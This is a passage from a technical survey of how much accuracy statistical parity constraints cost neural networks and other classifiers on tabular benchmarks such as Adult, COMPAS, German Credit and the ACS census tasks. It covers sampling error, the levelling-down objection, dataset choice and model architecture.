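The trivial baseline uses the same idea. The developer ignores the model for a random share *q* of people and gives them all the same prediction. The gap shrinks to 1 − *q* times its former size, and accuracy moves linearly towards that of the constant predictor. In the two-group example with uniform scores, refusing everyone is 55% accurate. Halving the gap this way lowers accuracy from 73.1% to 64.1%, while the best thresholds halve it with a loss of 0.09 points. On ACSMobility, where boosted trees barely beat a constant predictor, the trivial method halves the trees' gap and lowers accuracy by about 1 point. A fairness method with the same result on that task is no better than the trivial baseline.

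### Sampling error

If r_A and r_B are the rates of positive predictions, and n_A and n_B the numbers of test records in the two groups, the standard error of the parity gap is

√[r_A(1 − r_A)/n_A + r_B(1 − r_B)/n_B].

A 30% test set from German Credit has 300 records. With 93 women, 207 men and an acceptance rate of 70% in both groups, the formula gives a standard error of √(0.21/93 + 0.21/207) = 0.057, or 5.7 points. A 95% confidence interval therefore extends about 11 points on either side of the measured gap. Most of the error comes from the smaller group. Doubling the number of women would reduce the standard error to 4.6 points, but doubling the number of men would reduce it only to 5.3.

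Rivas and Frank's test set from Adult has 9,045 records, about two thirds of them men. At acceptance rates of 28% for men and 9% for women, close to those of their ordinary network, the standard error of the gap between the two rates is 0.8 points. The test set is therefore large enough to distinguish a gap of 5 points from one of 10, but not a gap of 1 point from one of 2.

The average parity gap over repetitions depends on whether the gaps keep their signs. On the German Credit test set, a classifier with exact parity would show an average absolute gap of 4.6 points, because errors in both directions count as positive. Its average signed gap would approach zero because those errors cancel.

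Repeating the train/test split reduces uncertainty less than the usual standard error formula implies, because the test sets overlap and all come from the same people. For ten German Credit splits with a standard deviation of 5.7 points, the formula gives a standard error of 5.7/√10 = 1.8 points. But the dataset has only 1,000 people, and even if every one of them served as a test record, the standard error would be about 3.1 points. More splits average out the random variation from splitting and training, but not the variation from which borrowers were sampled.

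The parity cost has its own sampling error. When two binary classifiers disagree about a record, exactly one of them is right, so the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is roughly

√(d/n),

where *d* is the share of the *n* test records on which they disagree. If the constraint changes 6% of decisions, this is 1.4 points on 300 records and 0.26 points on 9,045. Reducing it to 0.1 points would take 60,000 test records, more than the whole of Adult. The national ACS files are large enough. With a smaller table, a developer can report an interval for the cost, but can't honestly claim that the cost is zero because the measured difference is insignificant.

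### The best of many runs

Suppose a developer trains 50 networks with the same true accuracy, and any two of them disagree on 10% of records. Their test accuracies will differ by chance. If the sampling errors are roughly normal, the highest test accuracy will exceed the true accuracy by about 2.9 percentage points on the German Credit test set and 0.5 on Adult's.

A frontier drawn from test results repeats this mistake at every gap. The measured gaps are noisy too, so a network with a true gap of 5 points may appear to have none, and its accuracy then counts as accuracy under parity. With many runs, the frontier therefore consists largely of those that were lucky in accuracy, in the gap or in both. It also rises with the number of runs. On the German Credit test set, the best of 100 equally good networks would look more than a point better than the best of 10, so a researcher who tries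 more settings for a new method than for its rivals can report an improvement that doesn't exist.

Choosing the stopping epoch by its test results has the same effect. A developer avoids these problems by making every choice on the validation records. Some models will then exceed their target gap on the test records, and a model with a stricter limit may be more accurate than one with a looser limit. The developer should plot all of these models, including those below the upper edge, because discarding them would again select models by their test results.

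A shortage of training records lowers the models' true accuracy as well as the precision of the measurement. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, analyse this loss of accuracy for two groups that share one linear model. They define fairness as equal squared error in the two groups, so their formulas don't carry over directly to parity, but three of their results are still useful for measuring the cost of parity.

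Even when limited data barely raise the overall error, they can raise one group's error and lower the other's, so the trained model balances the two errors differently from how its developer intended. Fallah and colleagues also bound the distance between the trained models and their targets along the whole frontier at once. Halving the bound takes about four times as many records in each group. When collecting more data, the developer should divide the records more evenly between the groups if the relation between the columns and the outcome is very different in each and there is no other information about the columns' distribution. This holds even if the developer cares more about one group's error.

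The developer can repeat the experiment with half the training records. If the parity cost is clearly larger, some of the cost measured on the full table probably comes from a lack of records, and a larger table might reduce it.

### Error rates inside each group

A model can meet its parity target while its errors move from one group to another. The first section derived the parity gap for groups with equal true-positive and false-positive rates. Rivas and Frank give the general form. With b_A and b_B for the base rates,

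parity gap = b_A(TPR_A − TPR_B) + (1 − b_A)(FPR_A − FPR_B) + (b_A − b_B)(TPR_B − FPR_B).

The first two terms come from differences in the true-positive and false-positive rates. The third is the gap that would remain if both groups had group B's error rates. Swapping A and B gives an equally valid split with somewhat different terms, so a report should state which group's base rate it uses for the weights.

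In the two-group example, where the base rates are 50% and 40%, the optimal parity thresholds change the rates inside the groups as follows.

| | Group A, unconstrained | Group A, parity | Group B, unconstrained | Group B, parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive predictions | 50.0% | 44.4% | 37.5% | 44.4% |
| True-positive rate | 75.0% | 69.1% | 60.9% | 69.1% |
| False-positive rate | 25.0% | 19.8% | 21.9% | 28.0% |
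| Precision | 75.0% | 77.8% | 65.0% | 62.2% |
| Accuracy | 75.0% | 74.7% | 71.3% | 70.9% |

Precision is the share of accepted people whose label is positive. The identity splits the gap like this:

| Source of the gap | Unconstrained (points) | Parity (points) |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rates | 7.0 | 0 |
| False-positive rates | 1.6 | −4.1 |
| Base rates | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Total | 12.5 | 0 |

The true-positive rates end up equal, so the classifier also satisfies equal opportunity. This result is peculiar to the uniform scores, which make the true-positive rate depend only on the share of the group accepted. The false-positive rates still differ, which is more typical. Group A's was 3.1 points higher before the constraint, and group B's is 8.2 points higher after it.

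Some reversal of this kind is hard to avoid. If group A has the higher base rate and the predictions for group B carry any information, the third term is positive. Under exact parity, the first two terms must sum to a negative number, so group B must have the higher true-positive rate, the higher false-positive rate or both. An unconstrained model usually has the opposite pattern. On Adult, Rivas and Frank found that, on average, men had the higher true-positive rate under a loose parity budget and women had it under a tight one, although the budget at which the two rates crossed varied between runs.

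Measuring parity alone can't detect such changes. Rivas and Frank prove that a classifier with a parity gap of zero can have any difference in true-positive rates, up to 100 points. For instance, if both groups have a base rate of 50%, a classifier that accepts only the positives in one group and only the negatives in the other would accept half of each group, but its true-positive rates would be 100% and 0%.

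The audit is noisier than the parity measurement because each rate uses only part of a group. Only about 11% of the women in Adult have positive labels, which leaves around 330 in the test set. The standard error of the difference in true-positive rates is about 2.9 points, compared with 0.8 for the parity gap. A test set may therefore be too small to compare error rates between groups even when it is large enough to verify parity.

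The precision figures follow a general rule that Yang, Chang and Chen (2026) prove in *Fairness May Backfire*. The most accurate group-aware classifier under parity never lowers precision in the group that started with the higher acceptance rate and never raises it in the other. This is because the classifier rejects the weakest people it used to accept in group A and accepts people in group B who are weaker than those it already accepted. Yang and colleagues warn that group B may then look riskier, since more of its accepted members will default.

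### Levelling down

Lowering group A's rate to group B's closes a 12.5-point gap just as fully as raising group B's rate to group A's. The philosopher Derek Parfit made a similar point against egalitarianism. If equality is good in itself, making the better-off worse off is an improvement in one respect, even when nobody gains. *Does the End Justify the Means?* (Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy, 2022) discusses this levelling-down objection in connection with fairness metrics, which also depend only on the difference between groups.

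In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), the best-known criticism of fairness methods on these grounds, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell argue that researchers have reduced fairness to closing gaps between groups with the smallest loss of overall accuracy, and that many methods do this by making some or all groups worse off. Reporting only one accuracy and one gap hides this, because neither number shows which group's rates changed. They propose minimum rate constraints instead, which require every group to reach an acceptable level, such as a true-positive rate of at least 70%. A developer can't satisfy these constraints by harming the better-off group.

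There is evidence that levelling down occurs in large networks. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* reports that existing fairness methods made image classifiers fairer by degrading their performance for every group, most of all for the groups they had served best. That study concerns performance on images, not rates of positive predictions on tabular data, so it doesn't show how common levelling down is under parity constraints.

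Yang and colleagues prove that imposing parity on an optimal group-aware classifier never lowers the acceptance rate of the disadvantaged group, meaning the one that started with the lower rate. If a developer constrains a group-aware network and that group's rate falls, the cause is therefore the training or the sample, not parity. The guarantee does not extend to group-blind classifiers, where parity can lower both groups' rates or raise both, depending on the data.

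A small example shows how. Each group has 100 people, and the columns place everyone in one of three categories.

| Category | Group A | Group B | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 30 | 30 | 0.9 |
| Borderline | 20 | 5 | 0.55 |
| Weak | 50 | 65 | 0.1 |

The unconstrained classifier accepts the strong and borderline applicants, who make up 50% of group A and 35% of group B. A group-blind classifier has to treat all borderline applicants alike. The most accurate way for it to reach parity is to refuse all 25 of them, which lowers accuracy by 1.25 points. It then accepts 30% of each group, so both groups are worse off. The five borderline applicants in group B are what Yang and colleagues call masked candidates, people whose columns resemble those of the other group. The classifier refuses them because most people like them belong to group A.

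A group-aware classifier can reach parity at 35% by rejecting 15 borderline applicants, all from group A, which lowers accuracy by only 0.75 points. Group B loses nothing, as the theorem guarantees, but it also gains nothing, and group A loses 15 acceptances. This is the situation Parfit described. The theorem rules out harm to the disadvantaged group's acceptance rate, but it doesn't show that anyone benefits.

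Whether parity benefits the disadvantaged group also depends on how a positive prediction affects the people who receive it. In the lending case that Weerts and colleagues consider, a loan helps borrowers who repay and harms those who default. In the two-group example with uniform scores, parity raises group B's acceptance rate by 7 points, but about 53% of the people newly accepted would default, so more of the new loans would harm their recipients than help them. In Weerts and colleagues' hiring case, every candidate benefits from an interview and the number of interviews is fixed, so parity moves interviews from group A to group B without reducing the total.

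The philosophical reply to the objection is that parity can be justified without assuming that equality is good in itself, because the existing inequality may have arisen unjustly. Weerts and colleagues borrow the example of clerks who are more lenient with men's repayment deadlines, so that the records show more late payments by women. Men's higher approval rate is then partly due to the clerks' favoritism, and lowering it removes an advantage men should not have had. This reply seems sound where there is evidence of such a bias. It is a weaker defense of the group-blind rule in the example above, which takes acceptances away from the people it is supposed to help.

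A developer who wants to prevent that outcome can add a floor in step 4 that rejects any model that accepts fewer people from the disadvantaged group than the unconstrained model did. The check should cover every target gap, because Yang and colleagues show that under a group-blind rule, a group's acceptance rate can fall below its original level at one target gap and rise above it at a smaller one. The floor also lowers accuracy. In the three-category example, a group-blind classifier can reach exact parity at a 35% acceptance rate only by accepting one in fourteen of the borderline and weak applicants at random. This raises the parity cost from 1.25 to 4.4 points, and nearly all the people the floor adds in group B have a 10% chance of a positive label.

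## How the cost differs across datasets

In published results, statistical parity constraints lower the accuracy of neural networks by anywhere from 0.1 to more than 10 percentage points. The variation comes partly from the datasets and partly from the methods and how researchers prepare the data and report results.

### The Fair Fairness Benchmark

Han and colleagues built the Fair Fairness Benchmark (FFB) in 2023 to remove differences in data preparation between studies. Accuracies reported in five earlier papers had differed by up to 17 points on Adult and by 9 points on German Credit. FFB uses the same data preparation, splits and networks for every method. It covers ten tabular datasets and four face-image datasets, usually with groups defined in two ways, such as by sex and by race. The results come from 45,079 training runs.

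For the tabular datasets, every network is an MLP with two hidden layers of 256 units. Han and colleagues compare ordinary training with seven fairness methods. Three penalise a smooth version of the gap in parity, equal opportunity or equalized odds. Two penalise statistical dependence, one using mutual information and the other HSIC. The last two use an adversary, and one of them, LAFTR, also requires a hidden layer to keep enough information to reconstruct the input. To trace the trade-offs, Han and colleagues run each method at many strengths, such as 14 penalty weights between 0.2 and 4 for parity.

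To show several datasets in one plot, each model's utility and gap are divided by those of the unconstrained network. The unconstrained network is therefore at (1, 1), and a model with 0.98 for accuracy and 0.40 for the gap has 98% of that network's accuracy and 40% of its gap.

All the methods Han and colleagues tested gave up some utility to reduce the statistical parity gap. HSIC had the best overall trade-off on tabular data, though it did less well on images. A larger penalty weight usually meant a smaller gap, so developers could control the gap, but the results for adversarial debiasing followed no clear pattern. For most methods, the gap also varied much more between runs than accuracy did. Han and colleagues got stable gaps by stopping training only after the learning rate had fallen very low.

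Reporting accuracy as a share of the unconstrained network's accuracy makes datasets hard to compare. A constant predictor, which has no parity gap, reaches 88% on Adult. It reaches 99% on KDD Census, a larger income table in which 94% of records have the same label. A model that reached 99% with no parity gap would be remarkable on Adult, but on KDD Census it could be no better than a constant predictor.

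Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, compared five methods on Adult and COMPAS by the area each trade-off curve covers. FairBiNN came third on Adult and first on COMPAS, while group-specific thresholds came second on Adult and fourth on COMPAS. The COMPAS scores varied so much between runs that the order there is uncertain, but the best method overall may not be the best for a particular dataset. On a second score, which penalises settings that produce poor models, FairBiNN did worse than group-specific thresholds on both datasets, so control over a trained method is less dependable than FFB suggests.

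The evidence against adversarial training has grown. *FairContrast* (Tayebi, Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues, 2025) included a method called adversarial forgetting, which reduced the gap on Adult only from 18.6 points to 16.4. *Expressive Score-Based Priors for Distribution Matching with Geometry-Preserving Regularization* (Gong, Lim and Inouye, 2025) also describes adversarial training as unstable, but it cites FFB for this, so it is not independent evidence. HSIC's lead still needs a new test, because none of these three papers includes HSIC.

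### Tasks with little or no gap to close

Han and colleagues trained the unconstrained network ten times on each task, with new data splits and starting weights each time. The table gives their averages, with groups defined by sex. The last column is a calculated upper limit on how much accuracy a decision-maker who may use sex would lose under exact parity. It is the smaller group's share multiplied by the gap, or the network's accuracy advantage over a constant predictor, whichever is lower.

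| Task | Accuracy | Constant predictor | Parity gap (points) | Standard deviation of the gap | Smaller group | Upper limit on parity cost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 85.4% | 75.2% | 16.7 | 0.7 | 32% | 5.4 |
| COMPAS | 67.1% | 54.6% | 13.4 | 2.5 | 19% | 2.6 |
| ACSIncome | 82.3% | 58.8% | 9.1 | 0.3 | 47% | 4.3 |
| ACSTravelTime | 66.4% | 51.5% | 8.6 | 0.5 | 47% | 4.0 |
| German Credit | 75.4% | 70.0% | 7.4 | 4.4 | 31% | 2.3 |
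| KDD Census | 94.9% | 93.7% | 3.6 | 1.6 | 48% | 1.2 |
| ACSPublicCoverage | 71.9% | 63.3% | 2.1 | 0.6 | 44% | 0.9 |
| ACSEmployment | 81.6% | 54.3% | 0.6 | 0.2 | 49% | 0.3 |
| ACSMobility | 76.8% | 76.5% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 49% | 0.1 |

Four of the nine tasks have parity gaps below 4 points, and two have almost none, so a negligible loss of accuracy on one of these tasks hardly tests a parity method. On KDD Census and ACSMobility, the network gives more than 90% of people the same prediction, which leaves little room for a gap. On ACSEmployment, the network is 27 points more accurate than a constant predictor, but it predicts employment for men and women at nearly the same rate. ACSEmployment is still a useful test of equalized odds, where its gap is 10.8 points.

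The gap on German Credit averages 7.4 points, but its standard deviation is 4.4, so some runs begin with hardly any gap. Among the tabular tasks, Han and colleagues recommend only Adult, COMPAS, ACSIncome and ACSTravelTime for fairness research.

The gap also depends on how researchers define the groups and where the records come from. Measured by race instead of sex, the gap is 16.8 points on COMPAS and 12.2 on Adult. On ACSIncome, the gap by race is 9.8 points in FFB, but Kliachkin and colleagues found a gap of 19.6 points between white and non-white people in Oklahoma.

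A large gap can be closed with little loss of accuracy if one group is small. In FFB, Bank, a table of marketing calls to a bank's customers, has a gap of 10.9 points between two age groups. One group makes up only 2.6% of the records, so a decision-maker who is allowed to use age could close the gap while losing at most 0.3 points of accuracy.

### Published parity costs

FFB presents its trade-offs as plots, so the numbers in the table come from other studies. The table shows accuracy and the parity gap, in percentage points, before and after each intervention. Each loss in accuracy is the loss from reducing the gap to the level shown after the intervention.

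| Data and groups | Method | Before | After | Parity cost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | Reject option (2021) | 84.14%, gap 13.1 | 79.25%, gap 5.7 | 4.9 |
| Adult, sex | Reject option with private training (2021) | 84.14%, gap 13.1 | 82.98%, gap 4.8 | 1.2 |
| Adult, sex | Contrastive training (2025) | 84.5%, gap 18.6 | 84.4%, gap 2.6 | 0.1 |
| German Credit, age | Contrastive training (2025) | 78.5%, gap 31.3 | 78.0%, gap 1.0 | 0.5 |
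| Heritage Health, age | Contrastive training (2025) | 84.6%, gap 64.7 | 84.3%, gap 41.4 | 0.3 |
| Heritage Health, age | Normalizing flows (2021) | gap 39 | gap 8 | 3.9 |
| ACSIncome in Oklahoma, race | Constraint on losses (2025) | 79.1%, gap 19.6 | 75.6%, gap 11.6 | 3.5 |

The first two rows are from Pannekoek and Spigler (2021), *Investigating Trade-offs in Utility, Fairness and Differential Privacy in Neural Networks*. They trained a very small network, with two hidden layers of six units, and repeated each experiment ten times. Their fair network used reject option classification, a post-processing method that changes decisions near the threshold in favor of the disadvantaged group. It lost 4.9 points of accuracy, and results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points.

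That was a poor result even for its time. The trivial baseline from the previous section, which predicts a low income for a random 57% of people, would have had the same 5.7-point gap and 79.2% accuracy.

Pannekoek and Spigler also trained a network with differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit what the model can reveal about any one person. With the same post-processing, this network had a slightly smaller gap and lost only 1.2 points of accuracy, so the 4.9-point loss was far more than parity required.

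Tayebi and colleagues obtained the contrastive results by training a network to make its hidden representations of paired records more alike. They pair each high-income man with a randomly chosen high-income woman, and everyone else with someone of the same group and label. The accuracy loss of 0.1 points on Adult looks too small, and it should be read with caution because the figures combine each model's best accuracy with its worst gap over five runs. FairBiNN, the bilevel method from Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues, had a gap of 1.2 points and an accuracy of 82.9%, which is 1.6 points below the plain network in Tayebi and colleagues' comparison. Pannekoek and Spigler's private network lost 1.2 points of accuracy. Together, these two results make a loss of one to two points more believable for a gap below 5 points on Adult.

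The German Credit figure is even less reliable. On such a small dataset, even a classifier with exact parity would almost never keep its measured gap within 1 point on all five separate test samples, so a worst gap of 1.0 is weak evidence about the gap among new borrowers. Two rival methods in the same comparison, adversarial forgetting and CVIB, had accuracies of 68% and 69.5%, while approving everybody would have been right about 70% of the time with no gap.

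The two Heritage Health results are compatible because they cover different parts of the trade-off between accuracy and parity. Tayebi and colleagues closed about a third of the gap, and closing the first part loses the least accuracy. *Fair Normalizing Flows* (2021) reports a reduction from 39 points to 8, or about four fifths. Its method uses a separate reversible network for each of two groups and trains them to produce similar representations. Tayebi and colleagues divide patients into nine age groups, which probably explains why their initial gap is so much larger.

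For ACSIncome, the published pairs give only loose estimates of the accuracy lost. The Oklahoma experiment constrained average losses and left most of the parity gap. *FARE* (2022) reports 75.1% accuracy at a gap of 0.5 points by sex on the national file. This accuracy is 7 points below that of FFB's unconstrained network, but the comparison is poor because FFB uses a smaller file and the only input to FARE's network was which of six categories each person belonged to. The upper limit of 4.3 points in the earlier table is more informative.

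The evidence is weakest for COMPAS. Sakata and Fukuchi report the results as curves and areas, which don't give an exact accuracy loss at a stated gap. The calculated limit for sex is 2.6 points. For race, the nearest figure is an average loss of 1.7 points from an experiment with boosted trees, described below.

The choice of method changes the reported accuracy loss at least as much as the choice of dataset. In Tayebi and colleagues' comparison, CVIB lost 3.2 points on Adult and left a gap of 13.5. On Heritage Health, FCRL lost 6.4 points and left a gap of 44, while contrastive training lost 0.3 and left 41. To measure the effect of the dataset, researchers have to hold the method fixed.

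### Causes tested by experiment

In *Resource-constrained Fairness*, Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024) measured the cost of statistical parity for boosted trees. They fixed the number of people to select, as a university with limited places would, and compared selecting the highest scorers overall with selecting the same share of each group. They averaged the loss over selection rates from 1% to 100%.

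A study changed the Adult dataset one property at a time. Its main measure was the loss in precision, which rises and falls with the loss in accuracy when the number of people selected is fixed.

| Change to Adult | Effect on the cost of parity |
|---|---|
| Smaller difference in base rates | Lower |
| Fewer women in the data | Lower |
| Noise added to everyone's columns | Lower |
| Noise added to women's columns only | Higher |

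The theory of the minimum cost predicts the first two results, but the effects of noise are less obvious. Noise in everyone's columns makes the model worse at telling high earners from low earners, so replacing one person with another loses less accuracy. The cost of parity falls only because the model was already less accurate. Noise in the women's columns alone leaves the model good at finding high-earning men but poor at finding high-earning women. Parity then requires replacing men whose predictions are fairly certain with women whose predictions are uncertain, which raises the cost. A developer who finds an unusually high parity cost should therefore check whether the columns describe one group less well than the other.

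The accuracy loss also depended on how many people the model selected. If a model selects nearly everyone or hardly anyone, enforcing parity can change few decisions. In one case on Adult, the original selection rates were very unequal between groups, yet parity barely reduced precision. This is direct evidence that a large initial gap doesn't have to lead to a large loss.

These are the best tests of the causes, but they use boosted trees and a fixed number of selections, whereas a neural network with a threshold of 0.5 can change the number it accepts. The directions of the effects should be the same for neural networks, since they follow from the scores and not the type of model, but the sizes may differ.

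### Causes inferred from comparisons

The same study gives average losses for four datasets. Its law school task is to predict who will pass the bar exam, and its Dutch census task is to predict who has a high-level occupation.

| Dataset and groups | Smaller group | Difference in base rates (points) | Share × difference (points) | Average accuracy loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law school, race | 15.9% | 19.8 | 3.2 | 0.7 |
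| Adult, sex | 33.2% | 19.5 | 6.5 | 1.1 |
| COMPAS, race | 39.9% | 24.6 | 9.8 | 1.7 |
| Dutch census, sex | 49.9% | 29.9 | 14.9 | 2.6 |

The fourth column gives the calculated accuracy loss from exact parity if the features predicted every label perfectly. The measured losses follow the same order and are all between 17% and 22% of the calculated ones. Law school and Adult have nearly the same difference in base rates, so that difference alone can't explain why parity reduces accuracy less on the law school data. Goethals and colleagues suggest that the reason is the small size of the disadvantaged group, and the calculated losses support this explanation.

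Four tables are too few to establish a rule, and they differ in other properties too. The average includes selection rates at which parity barely lowers accuracy, and Goethals and colleagues find that the accuracy loss is largest near the rate an unconstrained classifier would choose. A developer could still use a fifth of the product as a first guess, but should expect a larger loss at the usual threshold.

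*Fair Normalizing Flows* reports a more extreme case on Crime, a dataset of American communities. Accuracy fell from 85% to 69% as the largest parity gap any classifier could produce from the network's representations fell from 100 points to 23. Accuracy fell only slightly on a law school dataset. The paper attributes large losses like the one on Crime to a strong correlation between the label and the protected attribute. This is consistent with the base-rate experiment on Adult, but nobody varied the correlation on Crime itself. The method also removes group information from the whole representation, which is more than parity requires.

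In theory, the loss of accuracy depends most directly on the share of records with scores near the threshold, because changing those decisions reduces accuracy the least. None of these comparisons reports that share for each dataset. The closest test is Sakata and Fukuchi's own method, which trains the network to move scores towards the parity threshold for records whose decisions change under exact parity. Using this method instead of thresholds on ordinary scores raised the area score from 0.785 to 0.801 on Adult and from 0.760 to 0.816 on COMPAS. The improvement on Adult is smaller than the standard deviation of either method's score over five runs. On COMPAS, it is larger than the new method's standard deviation (0.038) but smaller than that of ordinary thresholds (0.084). The role of scores near the threshold has strong mathematical support, but it has hardly been tested as an explanation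 of why datasets differ.

Class imbalance helps to explain the small gaps on KDD Census and ACSMobility, where the network nearly always predicts the common label. But Adult is also imbalanced, with three quarters of its people having the same label, and it has the largest gap by sex in FFB's table. *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance* (2024) describes an experiment that draws subsets of 1,100 records from Adult with chosen proportions of labels and of women. The same design could test how imbalance affects the accuracy lost to a constraint, but the paper uses it to study how fairness measures respond to those proportions.

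Proxies matter mainly for group-blind networks. Adult's "husband" and "wife" categories, which *Proxy Fairness* (2018) also notes are a strong clue to sex, probably let these networks reach parity with a smaller loss of accuracy than they would on a dataset with weaker clues. A simple test would be to delete the marital and relationship columns and measure the loss again, with and without sex as an input, but none of the studies above did this.

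### Faults of the standard datasets

Adult's most serious fault is its income threshold of $50,000. Ding and colleagues showed how few women earned more than that in 1994, and in the version of the dataset that Pannekoek and Spigler used, about 12% of women and 31% of men did. Since the difference in base rates affects the cost of parity, part of Adult's cost comes from the choice of threshold. A different threshold would change the base-rate difference, and probably the cost, for the same people and columns.

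Researchers also use different versions of the same dataset. Some keep all 48,842 records in Adult, while others drop incomplete rows and keep 45,222. For COMPAS, Han and colleagues use 6,172 records and predict reoffending, while Goethals and colleagues use 5,278 and predict low risk. Two papers may therefore report different accuracy costs for the same dataset because they prepared the data differently.

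Despite these problems, the 2026 review *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* finds that Adult, COMPAS and German Credit are still the most common test data for the methods it covers. Using them makes new results easy to compare with old ones, but doing well on all three is limited evidence that a method works elsewhere, because Adult uses an outdated income threshold, COMPAS is based on a contested risk tool, and German Credit covers only 1,000 borrowers.

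The census tasks are better because they are more recent, let researchers choose among states and prediction tasks, and are much larger, which makes measurements steadier. In FFB, the standard deviation of the gap by sex is 0.3 points on ACSIncome, compared with 0.7 on Adult, 2.5 on COMPAS and 4.4 on German Credit. ACSIncome keeps the $50,000 threshold, but incomes have risen since 1994, and about 41% of people in FFB's version are above it, compared with 25% in Adult. *Fairer and More Accurate Tabular Models Through NAS* (2023) added ACSIncome to Adult and COMPAS as a more modern test, and *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* uses 120 tasks from the 2018 survey.

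Adding tasks doesn't always improve a test. Three of the five original census tasks have gaps of about 2 points or less between men and women, and averaging over tasks like these can make a weak method appear to lose little accuracy. Researchers should report each task's initial gap and leave out tasks with little or no gap to close. Where possible, they should also include data from real decisions about loans, jobs or university places, because predicting a census answer doesn't decide any of these.

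## How the cost differs across architectures

Even on one dataset, the accuracy lost to a parity constraint can depend on the architecture, meaning the kind of model and its size. Some architectures produce better scores than others. Some have so much capacity that they can satisfy the constraint on the training records but violate it on new ones. Some group-blind models also infer a person's group from the other columns more accurately than others do. Most published comparisons don't separate these effects.

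### Better scores

More informative scores can only raise the frontier, but they can also raise the parity cost, as they did in the earlier two-group example.

Two architectures with the same accuracy and gap before the constraint can have very different parity costs, because the cost depends heavily on how well the model ranks people near the threshold. In the version of that example with uniform scores, a crude model that only separates true scores above 0.5 from those below makes the same decisions as the best unconstrained classifier, so it has the same accuracy of 73.1% and the same gap of 12.5 points. But it can't distinguish between the people it accepts in group A, whose average score is 0.75. Its best way to reach parity is to reject a random quarter of them, and each rejection adds half an error on average. Accuracy falls to 70.0%, a parity cost of 3.1 points instead of 0.35.

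A network that isn't given the protected attribute can also lose less accuracy by inferring it, as image experiments by Lohaus and colleagues suggested. In tabular data, a flexible network may be able to infer the group from combinations of columns that a linear model can't detect.

### Logistic regression and a small network on Adult

Rivas and Frank trained logistic regression and an MLP with 64 hidden units under the same parity budgets. Both models are group-blind and take 102 inputs. Logistic regression has 103 parameters and the MLP has 6,657. The budget limits the squared soft gap, so budgets from 0.005 to 0.025 cap the soft gap at 7.1 to 15.8 points.

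Rivas and Frank also used adversarial training on all the constrained models. At each step, an algorithm makes small changes to six numerical columns, such as age and working hours, to raise the prediction loss, and the model then trains on the altered records. This method doesn't involve a network that predicts the protected attribute. Rivas and Frank tested the models on clean records and under attacks that changed each column by up to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations. The table shows balanced accuracy and the parity gap in points, averaged over three seeds. The first row is adversarial training without a parity budget.

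| Budget | Logistic regression, clean | Logistic regression, strongest attack | MLP, clean | MLP, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0%, gap 18.5 | 71.9%, gap 19.2 | 77.5%, gap 18.3 | 74.2%, gap 18.9 |
| 0.025 | 72.7%, gap 14.7 | 70.7%, gap 15.4 | 76.4%, gap 15.0 | 73.1%, gap 14.8 |
| 0.020 | 71.3%, gap 12.1 | 69.2%, gap 11.9 | 75.5%, gap 12.8 | 72.1%, gap 12.2 |
| 0.015 | 69.1%, gap 9.1 | 67.3%, gap 9.2 | 74.3%, gap 10.0 | 71.1%, gap 9.6 |
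| 0.010 | 67.3%, gap 6.7 | 65.3%, gap 6.3 | 73.0%, gap 7.9 | 69.9%, gap 7.3 |
| 0.005 | 61.1%, gap 1.3 | 59.0%, gap 0.3 | 69.9%, gap 4.1 | 67.0%, gap 2.9 |

Under the two weaker attacks, balanced accuracy was between the clean value and the value under the strongest attack, and the gaps hardly changed.

At the middle budget, on clean records, logistic regression lost 4.9 points of balanced accuracy and the MLP lost 3.2. This 1.7-point difference overstates the MLP's advantage, because the MLP had a larger parity gap at that budget. Interpolating between budgets allows a comparison at equal parity gaps.

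| Parity gap on clean records (points) | Balanced accuracy lost, logistic regression | Balanced accuracy lost, MLP |
|---|---|---|
| 14.7 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 9.1 | 4.9 | 3.8 |
| 6.7 | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| 4.1 | 9.7 | 7.6 |

The two models start out level, and the MLP's advantage grows to about 2 points as the gap narrows.

These losses are larger than the one to two points of accuracy that other studies of Adult suggested, mostly because they are measured in balanced accuracy. A quarter of the records are positive, so in balanced accuracy a missed high earner counts three times as much as a wrongly accepted low earner. Both models narrowed the gap mainly by accepting fewer men. At the middle budget, logistic regression's acceptance rate fell from 24.9% to 16.5% for men and rose from 6.4% to 7.3% for women. The published group rates imply that ordinary accuracy fell by only about 1.0 point for logistic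 regression and 0.5 for the MLP. AUC fell from 0.889 to 0.886 for logistic regression and from 0.908 to 0.904 for the MLP.

Three seeds aren't enough to establish that the MLP loses less. Its loss was smaller in all three under the strongest attack at the middle budget, by 0.8, 1.6 and 2.1 points, but the 95% confidence interval from these values runs from about −0.1 to 3.1 points, even before correcting for the different gaps. Adversarial training may also have put the linear model at a disadvantage. Without any parity budget, it lowered clean balanced accuracy by 2.4 points for logistic regression and 0.7 for the MLP. Rivas and Frank note that their study lacks a control with parity-constrained training but no attacks.

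Adult is also an unusual dataset for comparing architectures, because even a linear model can infer many people's sex from its "husband" and "wife" categories. The MLP might have a larger advantage on a dataset with subtler proxies, but it might overfit a much smaller dataset and lose its advantage.

### Depth, width and the choice of base model

There is little evidence that depth matters much, but the available studies don't test parity directly. *Deep Fair Learning* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) varied depth and width over a 7.5-fold range in the number of parameters. Accuracy varied by 1.4 points and the gap between the groups' score distributions by 1.0. The penalty targeted separation, the criterion behind equalized odds. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026) found only minor differences between one, two and three hidden layers, but its task was salary prediction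 and its penalty was based on individual fairness.

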